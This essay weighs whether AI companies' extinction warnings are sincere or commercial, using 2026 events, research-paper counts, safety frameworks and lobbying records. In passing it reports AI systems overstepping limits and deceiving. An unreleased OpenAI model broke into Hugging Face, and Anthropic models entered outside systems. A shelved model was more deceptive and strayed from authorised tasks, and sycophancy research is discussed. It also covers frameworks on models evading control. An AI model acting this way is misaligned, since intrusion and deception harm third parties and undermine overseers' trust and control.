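Honest people can still emphasise the wrong risks, partly because they choose where to work. Someone who fears extinction is more likely to study AI safety and to join a company that talks about it. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understand the risks well. This matches the signing rates for Pacing the Frontier, which were three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI.

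Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Nolan reported. Anthropic may promote worried people, or worried people may have joined earlier. Senior staff may also have better information, so his observation does not prove self-selection.

A self-selected group can differ greatly from the rest of a field. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 50.5% on average, against 16.2% among the researchers in the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that self-selection probably accounts for part of the gap. The question was also worded slightly differently, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

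People who fear an AI catastrophe and think building AI is wrong tend to stay away from AI companies or resign, while those who fear it but think their own work helps tend to remain. A company can therefore end up with staff who worry deeply about catastrophe and are confident that they make it less likely. They would naturally talk more about losing control of AI than about defrauded customers, without meaning to distract anyone.

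People also tend to judge their own side kindly. In an experiment that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1995, students read the same file from a real lawsuit and predicted how much a judge would award. Students playing the plaintiff predicted a larger award than those playing the defendant, although both could earn money for an accurate answer. The gap was smaller when students learned which side they were on only after reading the file.

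The evidence from AI companies is more anecdotal. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "tried to prioritize caution over speed". Coxon says its staff are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no competitor will be as responsible. Amodei has more to lose than Coxon by concluding that the company is reckless. His judgement is the more favourable one, as we would expect if his reasoning were motivated, though he may also be right.

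A warning can become a reason to build. If powerful AI is coming anyway and careless people might build it, a careful person may feel obliged to build it first. Altman reasoned this way in May 2015, three months after his blog post, in an email to Musk that was later released in their litigation. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be talked out of developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. By the end of the year the two men had co-founded OpenAI. Altman's fear came before his decision to build, and he connected the two himself.

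Alexander (2026) defends a version of this reasoning in *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for the view that companies worried about AI should "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness". He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants companies that care about safety to be as far ahead as possible, so they can stop just short of superintelligence and "burn the lead" by spending their months of advantage on safety research. They would release the system just before less careful competitors caught up.

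Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, finds this hard to distinguish in practice from an openly nationalistic race. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he sums up the reasoning behind both plans as "Powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys", and therefore we should accelerate. In his view, ambitious and careful people can use the same argument to justify the same behaviour. The argument can be right, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to somebody worse, but every company can make it about every other company.

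Psychologists have studied a related effect called moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. The experiments mostly involve small choices in a laboratory, and attempts to replicate them have had mixed results. The 2015 email is better evidence of how this kind of reasoning works at AI companies, although it is only one case.

### What happened in September 2026?

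The executives gave their strongest warnings so far in September 2026, while two of their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 or 8 September (news reports differ) and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

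Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September, as did the other executives' agreement. Altman wrote that the subject had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Two days later Musk told a podcast audience that people should believe Anthropic and OpenAI staff who call their own models very dangerous. A photograph in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) shows Altman addressing the United Nations Security Council during a session on AI on 23 September.

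Five days later the Associated Press examined what the companies stood to gain, in an analysis that Hürriyet Daily News carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026). The analysis connects the warnings to the coming share sales and to the American midterm elections in November. According to the analysis, the companies saw Coxon's resignation as a chance to advertise their own safety work and appear as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital.

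Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the conversation had moved to existential risk "once again" at the expense of dangers that exist today. Her main example was military AI, which she said is already helping to kill people. The analysis also mentions surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres and hacking incidents as subjects the companies would rather avoid.

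Amodei's essay partly supports Shoker's complaint. Near the beginning he lists the risks of losing control of AI, its misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, but not military use or data centres. He was hardly avoiding the subject of hacking, though, since he gives the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two main reasons for slowing down and acknowledges Anthropic's own incidents. Her complaint is therefore more convincing if it means that he leaves out some present dangers than if it means that he ignores them all.

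Coxon's resignation also can't have been the only reason for the executives' calls, because senior people at OpenAI were already discussing a slowdown. Nolan reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that he favoured voluntary steps to slow development, along with binding rules. In July, more than a thousand employees had asked for ways to pace AI. The resignation may still have brought the announcement forward or made it more prominent.

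The timing of the share sales is equally hard to interpret, because everything that might explain Amodei's essay falls within the same few months. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a listing in June and reportedly hoped to complete it as early as mid-October. Amodei says he wrote when he did because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and because of the Hugging Face attack in July. Altman spoke up even though OpenAI's own listing had slipped towards 2027, but he still had future investors to consider.

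### What did the warnings earn and cost?

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, thinks the warnings are good for business. He told the Associated Press that the largest AI companies could present themselves as the safest choice for investors, chipmakers and business partners, and so block the growth of smaller competitors. He called this "genius" and said the large companies would all make a lot of money.

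This is an expert's opinion about a strategy, and he did not measure how investors reacted. Investors were already enthusiastic before Amodei's essay. On 9 September, Nolan reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Karpf notes that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row and planned to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The September warnings cannot have produced these figures, although a long-standing reputation for caution may have helped.

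A company that advertises through fear would probably also exaggerate what its models can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while the public and most professional forecasters had expected too little. Developments that leaders predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This makes it harder to dismiss their warnings as hype, though leaders who forecast AI's capabilities well could still be wrong about whether it will cause a disaster.

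The executives were on the popular side. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Few thought either party was better at handling AI, so a company that took the public's side before the midterms could hope for influence with whoever won. Anthropic also sought influence more directly, by circulating a draft bill in Congress.

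But President Trump disagreed with the executives. He called fears about AI a "hoax" and opposed a slowdown because he thought it would help China. According to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026), he signed an agreement in late September that listed voluntary steps for the companies and largely left them to police themselves. The agreement is little evidence of what the companies wanted. A critic could see it as the result they were hoping for, but Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly asked for regulation, and Trump had his own reasons for refusing it.

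Local politicians took the warnings more seriously, which created a different kind of problem for the companies. On 5 October the New York City Council heard from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and from former employees who described a reckless culture. The council was considering whether to require outside approval for AI systems in the city and to give whistleblowers a share of any fines. Its speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know and that it didn't matter, because even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". When a company says its product might cause a catastrophe, officials can reasonably ask how likely that is and why the company still sells it.

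A company usually loses more by acting on a warning than by giving one. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it lost several weeks and whatever it had spent preparing the release.

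That sacrifice makes it harder to argue that OpenAI's concern is only talk. But a company that was not worried about extinction might have made it too, because customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Meanwhile, OpenAI told reporters in early September that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, two weeks before Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

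The benefits and harms to the companies were more evenly balanced than Alexander suggests when he calls a plot to profit from the warnings "incredibly dumb". The warnings invited regulation, awkward questions and the president's hostility. They also matched public opinion, helped the companies look responsible and gave them a say in how governments might regulate AI. Nobody has measured whether the benefits were larger. Executives who believed in the danger had several commercial reasons to say so, though a sensible executive who didn't believe in it might have stayed quiet, as most industries do.

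### Which evidence separates belief from strategy?

Amodei's proposals are consistent with either sincere or strategic motives. He says pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and that a coordinated version would not require companies to sacrifice "commercial advantage". A sincere person would want a plan like this because competitors could accept it, but so would a strategic person who wanted to give nothing up. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls the proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is slowing its own development. That is a fair criticism of the plan but weak evidence of a hidden motive, since a sincere company may also refuse to slow down alone.

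The one step Anthropic promised to take alone was to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would check its safety practices and report incidents, which could embarrass the company around the time of its listing. That risk makes the promise slight evidence of sincerity. But the promise would also reassure investors, and Amodei wants governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors.

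Statements that damage the speaker's own company are more informative. Besides giving his estimate of the risk of extinction, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. Anthropic's main selling point is its carefulness, and it was about to ask the public for money, so the admission had no obvious benefit for him or his employer. But he is a researcher, not an executive, so it is better evidence of what the staff think than of what the people who decide on releases think.

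Executives' private statements are also useful evidence, because they were not meant to impress customers. In 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race by building a coalition of laboratories that might eventually work with an international body. Amodei proposed much the same plan in an essay nine years later. Alexander takes this story from the New Yorker and adds that Amodei kept insisting internally that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release. Amodei was therefore arguing for coordination when it was an obstacle to his employer's business, which is some of the best evidence that he means it.

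The same story is less flattering to OpenAI. Hedley recalled that the company's president, Greg Brockman, didn't see how a coalition would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money and win. This is one person's recollection of a colleague he disagreed with. But it suggests there may be no single answer to whether OpenAI means its warnings, since one person there can be frightened of the technology while another works out how to sell it.

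A stronger test would be whether a leading company ever gives up its lead as Alexander hopes. It would have to hold back a profitable model for months, while a competitor caught up, because of a danger its customers had not noticed. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was a small step in that direction, but it set the company back weeks rather than months, and customers would have noticed the model's faults.

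## Which risks do the companies study and set limits for?

Executives can change what they say more easily than their companies can change what they research or which test results can delay a product. If talk of catastrophe draws the companies' attention away from present harm to the public, few of their papers would study that harm and few of their release rules would depend on it.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with the number from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). It focuses mainly on post-deployment research, which studies how AI systems behave and what they cause once people use them. Most of the team work at the AI Disclosures Project, part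 of the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit.

### How did they count?

The team searched OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic and few from OpenAI, so they added research papers and blog posts from those companies' websites. They left out system cards and product announcements. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI.

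To find the papers about safety and reliability, the team searched for 23 terms such as "bias", "privacy", "risk" and "testing", which matched about half the papers. They then used an OpenAI language model to check the titles and abstracts of that half. This left 1,178 papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities, and the team again used a language model to put each into just one of eight categories. Several papers on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, were put under alignment, so the team also ran separate keyword searches for high-stakes topics.

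Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the team divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half its citations. After this adjustment, the companies had 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities had 3,578.

The companies' safety work concentrated on alignment, which tries to make models behave as people intend, and on testing and evaluation. Both had grown quickly. Strauss and colleagues write that research on ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers". Company papers average 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers, so a subject that companies neglect may get less attention from the whole field.

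### What are the 4% and the 6% shares of?

The study's best-known result is that only 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578) deal with high-stakes uses and liabilities, such as medicine, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These percentages are shares of all the papers on generative AI, not just the safety papers, and most of the other company papers have nothing to do with safety. Safety and reliability make up a larger share of the companies' research (about 16%) than of the universities' (about 12%).

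The team published the number of papers on each topic. Dividing by each group's total shows where the difference comes from.

| Topic of the keyword search | University papers | Company papers | Share of university total | Share of company total | Classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 26% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 38% |
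| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 55% |
| Behaviour, such as sycophancy and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 94% |

The searches for medicine and finance picked up any abstract with a word like "hospital" or "financial", and few of those papers were about safety. A paper on using a language model to summarise financial reports would count, even if it didn't study any danger. Without these two topics, the shares are about 3.4% for companies and 3.7% for universities, ignoring the few papers that match more than one topic. The 4-to-6 gap is therefore weak evidence that companies neglect present harm more than universities do.

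Companies published proportionally twice as much as universities about accuracy, but only about a third as much about misinformation. Invented facts annoy the customer who is paying for the model, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. The numbers are small, but companies seem to study the present harms that make their products worse to use and leave more of the rest to others. A company that never mentioned extinction would have the same incentive.

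### Do the companies neglect harm to users?

Companies and universities both published very little on how AI affects its users' behaviour. The searches found six company papers and 16 university papers, none of which covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots. Commercial interest can't fully explain the gap, because universities have no chatbots to protect.

Companies' special access is an innocent explanation for which risks they study, but probably not a complete one. Few academics have the computers and access needed for experiments on the training of the largest models, so it makes sense for companies to do them. But companies also have records of what their users ask, how the models answer and what goes wrong, which outsiders can rarely see. If access decided what companies study, we would expect them to publish a lot about the effects of their products too.

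Strauss and colleagues think the companies avoid publishing such work because the records could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation and lead to lawsuits. This is plausible, but a count of publications can't show whether the companies did the research and kept it private. The team noticed that fewer papers came out in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Product teams may also fix problems without writing papers about them.

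The team also blames the influence of thinkers who worry about existential risk. They point out that alignment research grew out of those thinkers' work, and that this tradition treats the model itself, rather than the way people use it, as the source of danger. The history is suggestive, but the count of papers isn't enough to test this explanation. Google DeepMind and Microsoft account for 88% of the company papers, OpenAI and Anthropic together account for only 8%, and xAI isn't in the sample. The published table also doesn't break down the high-stakes topics by company, so readers can't check whether the companies that warn most about catastrophe study present-day harms least.

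The finding that companies concentrate on work before release also depends partly on how the team defined its categories. One was named "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", so every alignment paper counted as work before release, even though research that stops a chatbot flattering people affects its users every day. For papers on testing, the team used two language models to estimate how many dealt substantively with issues after release. The estimates ranged from 15% to 35%, with little difference between companies and universities.

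Since the count ended in March 2025, companies have published work on some of the subjects missing from it. In an experiment on manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two AI conditions or a comparison without AI, and measured their attitudes before and after. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for emotional reliance in October 2025, but published the results in a system card, a kind of document that Strauss and colleagues excluded.

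### Which dangers can stop a release?

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks are better evidence of a company's priorities than research papers, because a bad result on a framework's tests can delay a product.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of capability: helping with biological or chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in one of these, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI needs safeguards even during development, and promises to halt development until it has worked out what they should be. OpenAI also studies some other capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself or undermine its safeguards, but sets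 no thresholds for them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the combined risks of automated AI research and models that escape human control. Google leaves other dangers to its wider "AI responsibility and safety practices".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it can help people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and another if it can replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones. The other two apply to models with enough access and independence to carry out catastrophic sabotage, and to models that can automate or greatly accelerate research. Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns.

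| Danger | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Threshold | No separate threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Threshold | No separate threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Models that evade human control | Research only | Lower-level threshold | Threshold |
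| Persuasion and manipulation | Removed in April 2025 | Exploratory threshold | No threshold |
| Emotional dependence, bias, job losses | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

As the critics say, all three companies set limits on catastrophic risks, and none sets one for emotional dependence, bias or job losses. The companies still do some research on these subjects. OpenAI says it studies emotional well-being and bias in its products, and Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use Claude at work. But no result from this research automatically delays a model.

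OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This defence is reasonable because a rule that can stop a release needs a clear trigger, and a company that stopped for every possible harm would never release anything.

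Besides size, OpenAI sets four other conditions. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be new, meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last two conditions tend to exclude present harms, however large they become in total. Biased hiring existed long before chatbots, and emotional dependence develops slowly. Job losses could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but they would probably be gradual, and governments could compensate people for them.

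OpenAI writes that Meta's framework partly inspired these conditions. Meta's chief executive complains about "doom", so a company can write its rules this way without fearing extinction. Catastrophes are also easier for any company to include in its rules, because its current products have usually not caused one.

The thresholds can still delay training and increase computing needs. In August 2026, OpenAI thought its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and one of its unreleased models had already broken into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training that prepares models for release and put its largest training run on hold. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that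 Astra was its first model at the Critical level and required stronger safeguards. By then the company had also decided to rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

A company can also stop a release for reasons outside its framework. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its alignment test results, although alignment is not one of the three capabilities with a threshold. OpenAI could also shelve a model for making people dependent on it, but has not promised to.

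The promises also have exceptions, even for the catastrophic risks the companies emphasise most. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided it says so publicly, stays more careful than the competitor and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google may consider whether similar models with weaker protections are already available. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

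### Why did OpenAI drop persuasion while Google added it?

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as a risk. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. When OpenAI published the new version in April 2025, Fortune reported that under the old rules the company would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

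OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its new criteria for severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would deal with them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Some experts praised the new framework's clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called the argument about persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society would have to respond, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking the danger.

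OpenAI's removal of persuasion weakens the claim that the company advertises its models by making them sound frighteningly powerful, since a machine that could talk anyone into anything would have suited that purpose well. But the removal does fit the complaint that companies overlook the dangers of their current products. Chatbots can already persuade their users, and a ban on political campaigning only applies to customers who misuse the product, not to a chatbot that influences someone during an ordinary conversation.

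Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. A company representative told Axios that it had developed new tests involving human participants. The April 2026 version of the framework keeps the threshold but calls it "exploratory" and notes that it may change substantially.

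Google expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than some other harms, and thinks society can partly defend itself. It therefore sees reason not to spend too much on securing models capable of manipulation against theft, but still includes manipulation in its framework. That makes OpenAI's decision look more like a choice than a necessity. But Google's threshold covers only people misusing a model to cause large-scale harm, so it would not clearly apply to a chatbot that kept lonely people talking because its maker benefited from their attention.

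Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's policies because of new laws. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its voluntary rules a year earlier. The company still uses the separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

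### Do the companies publish findings that make them look bad?

The best evidence against the accusation is that companies publish embarrassing facts about their own models. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that four of its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. A company trying to direct all attention to distant dangers or to its rivals would not want to publicise this. Amodei had also acknowledged such incidents before the prospectus listed them.

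OpenAI was similarly frank about the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in secret, since the victim was another company, but it didn't have to explain its mistake so clearly.

These disclosures are weaker evidence against the claim that warnings are advertising, because a model that breaks into other companies' computers is dangerous but also obviously capable, and customers may want that capability. The disclosures also don't show that companies will admit to harming ordinary users.

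Research on sycophancy is more telling because flattery makes a model look worse without making it look powerful. Strauss and colleagues describe three such papers from Anthropic. In one, Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and that models trained on such preferences learn to flatter. In another, Perez and colleagues found that more training of this kind can make some problems worse, for example by strengthening a model's political views. These papers trace the fault to a standard way of training chatbots rather than to a hostile user or a rival. Similarly, when Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models for several dangerous capabilities, persuasion received the highest risk score, above cyberattacks.

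OpenAI has also published unflattering results about users in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests of how ChatGPT responded to people with mental health problems or signs of emotional reliance. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and said an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. A reduction that large implies that the earlier version, already in use, had often responded badly. OpenAI published these results after making the improvement, when they were partly good news, and while AI companies faced lawsuits over harm to users. Still, this was a detailed account of a present danger from its own product, and a count of research papers would miss it.

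Companies also report how criminals use their models. In April 2025, Anthropic described people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake social media accounts. Strauss and colleagues object that such reports are almost entirely about malicious users and ignore equivalent harm from ordinary commercial use. This is a fair description of these reports, though companies do study some harms from ordinary use elsewhere, such as sycophancy and emotional reliance.

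Companies still decide which of these findings to publish. To make outsiders less dependent on those decisions, Strauss and colleagues propose giving them access to records of how people use AI, with personal details protected. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. In return, companies would get some legal protection, as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a different kind of access in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It invited four outside organisations to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Their work could show how well OpenAI controls its models, but academics studying how ChatGPT affects its users would still need the usage records.

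## What do the companies lobby for when a law would bind them?

A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it chooses, but it has to obey a law until a legislature changes it, so its position on a bill shows how much outside control it will accept. Executives who mean their warnings should support at least some laws that would cost their companies money or slow them down. If the critics are right, the companies will call for regulation in general while opposing or weakening the bills that would affect their products.

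### What do lobbying disclosures record?

Organisations that lobby the US federal government have to report every three months how much they spent, who lobbied for them, which parts of government those people contacted, and which bills or subjects they discussed. The reports do not give the company's position or divide its spending by subject. They also leave out lobbying of state governments, which have made most of America's binding AI rules. Donations to political committees that spend money on elections appear in separate filings.

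OpenAI and Anthropic spend much less on lobbying than the older technology companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, both company records according to Quartz (2026). Adding the first-quarter figures from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) brings the totals for the first half of the year to roughly $3.5 million for Anthropic and $2.2 million for OpenAI.

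Spending on lobbying is rising fast. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Google and Microsoft each spent as much in the second quarter as in any quarter since 2020. Along with Meta, they spent the most on AI lobbying in 2025, when Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for such work, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

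In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, searched lobbying filings for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found 3,570 lobbyists who had worked on these subjects at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 2.7 times as many as in 2022. The total looks larger because it includes lobbyists for whom AI was a small part of the job, but the search also misses filings that use vaguer words, such as "energy infrastructure" for data centres.

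The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55 and Google 45, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 31 organisations with the most. More than 1,000 organisations lobbied on AI that year, including software companies such as Intuit and Adobe, the retailer Walmart and the American Hospital Association. Companies that both build AI and warn of catastrophe therefore account for only a small part of AI lobbying.

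The subjects listed in the filings are weak evidence of what a company wants. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among Anthropic's subjects. According to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), Meta lobbied on bills about children's online safety and AI regulation. Either company could have been asking for stricter rules or trying to stop them. Letters to legislators, public statements and leaked documents are more informative.

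### Laws about catastrophic risk

Critics often point to OpenAI's lobbying in Europe. In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, the company sent European officials a paper on the draft AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. TIME obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and described it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model it was then selling, was not high-risk in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. It also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. OpenAI said the Act's labelling rules would be enough, and the final Act did not include the amendment.

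In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and take the licence away from companies that broke safety standards. Later that month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, and then said it had no plans to leave.

The licences Altman wanted would have applied mainly to models nobody had built yet, while the European rules would have covered products OpenAI was already selling. His requests did not strictly contradict each other, since he wanted licences for models above a high threshold of capability, and GPT-3 was too weak to cause most of the disasters he worried about. OpenAI also told TIME that European policymakers had asked for its comments.

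California's SB 1047 was a harder test because it dealt with the catastrophes the executives had warned about. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than almost any model then in use. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if their carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

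OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks. Musk said it was a "tough call" but supported the bill. More than a hundred current and former employees of frontier AI companies also supported it, some of them contradicting their employers.

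Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 only if the legislature changed it. Among other things, it wanted to remove the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had happened, and it opposed creating a new agency to oversee the largest models. The legislature made several of these changes. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

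A year later Newsom signed a weaker law by the same senator. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before he signed. OpenAI did not, and in a letter to Newsom it asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

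Anthropic's endorsement is good evidence against the claim that the warnings are meant to shut out competitors, since most of the law's duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the law, which it said would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want laws that formalise what they already do, because they avoid new compliance costs while their competitors have to reach the same standard.

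When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that it was too broad and that its fines were a risk to smaller companies. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of its sponsors, replied that he had written it to exclude small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Both Anthropic and OpenAI then welcomed it.

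### Should Congress override the states?

The companies disagree most openly about preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) describes it as a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025. That spring the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Google, Meta and Microsoft had lobbied for the plan, and OpenAI had asked the White House for preemption in March, in return for a voluntary partnership between the companies and the federal government. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that the House plan was "too blunt", and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

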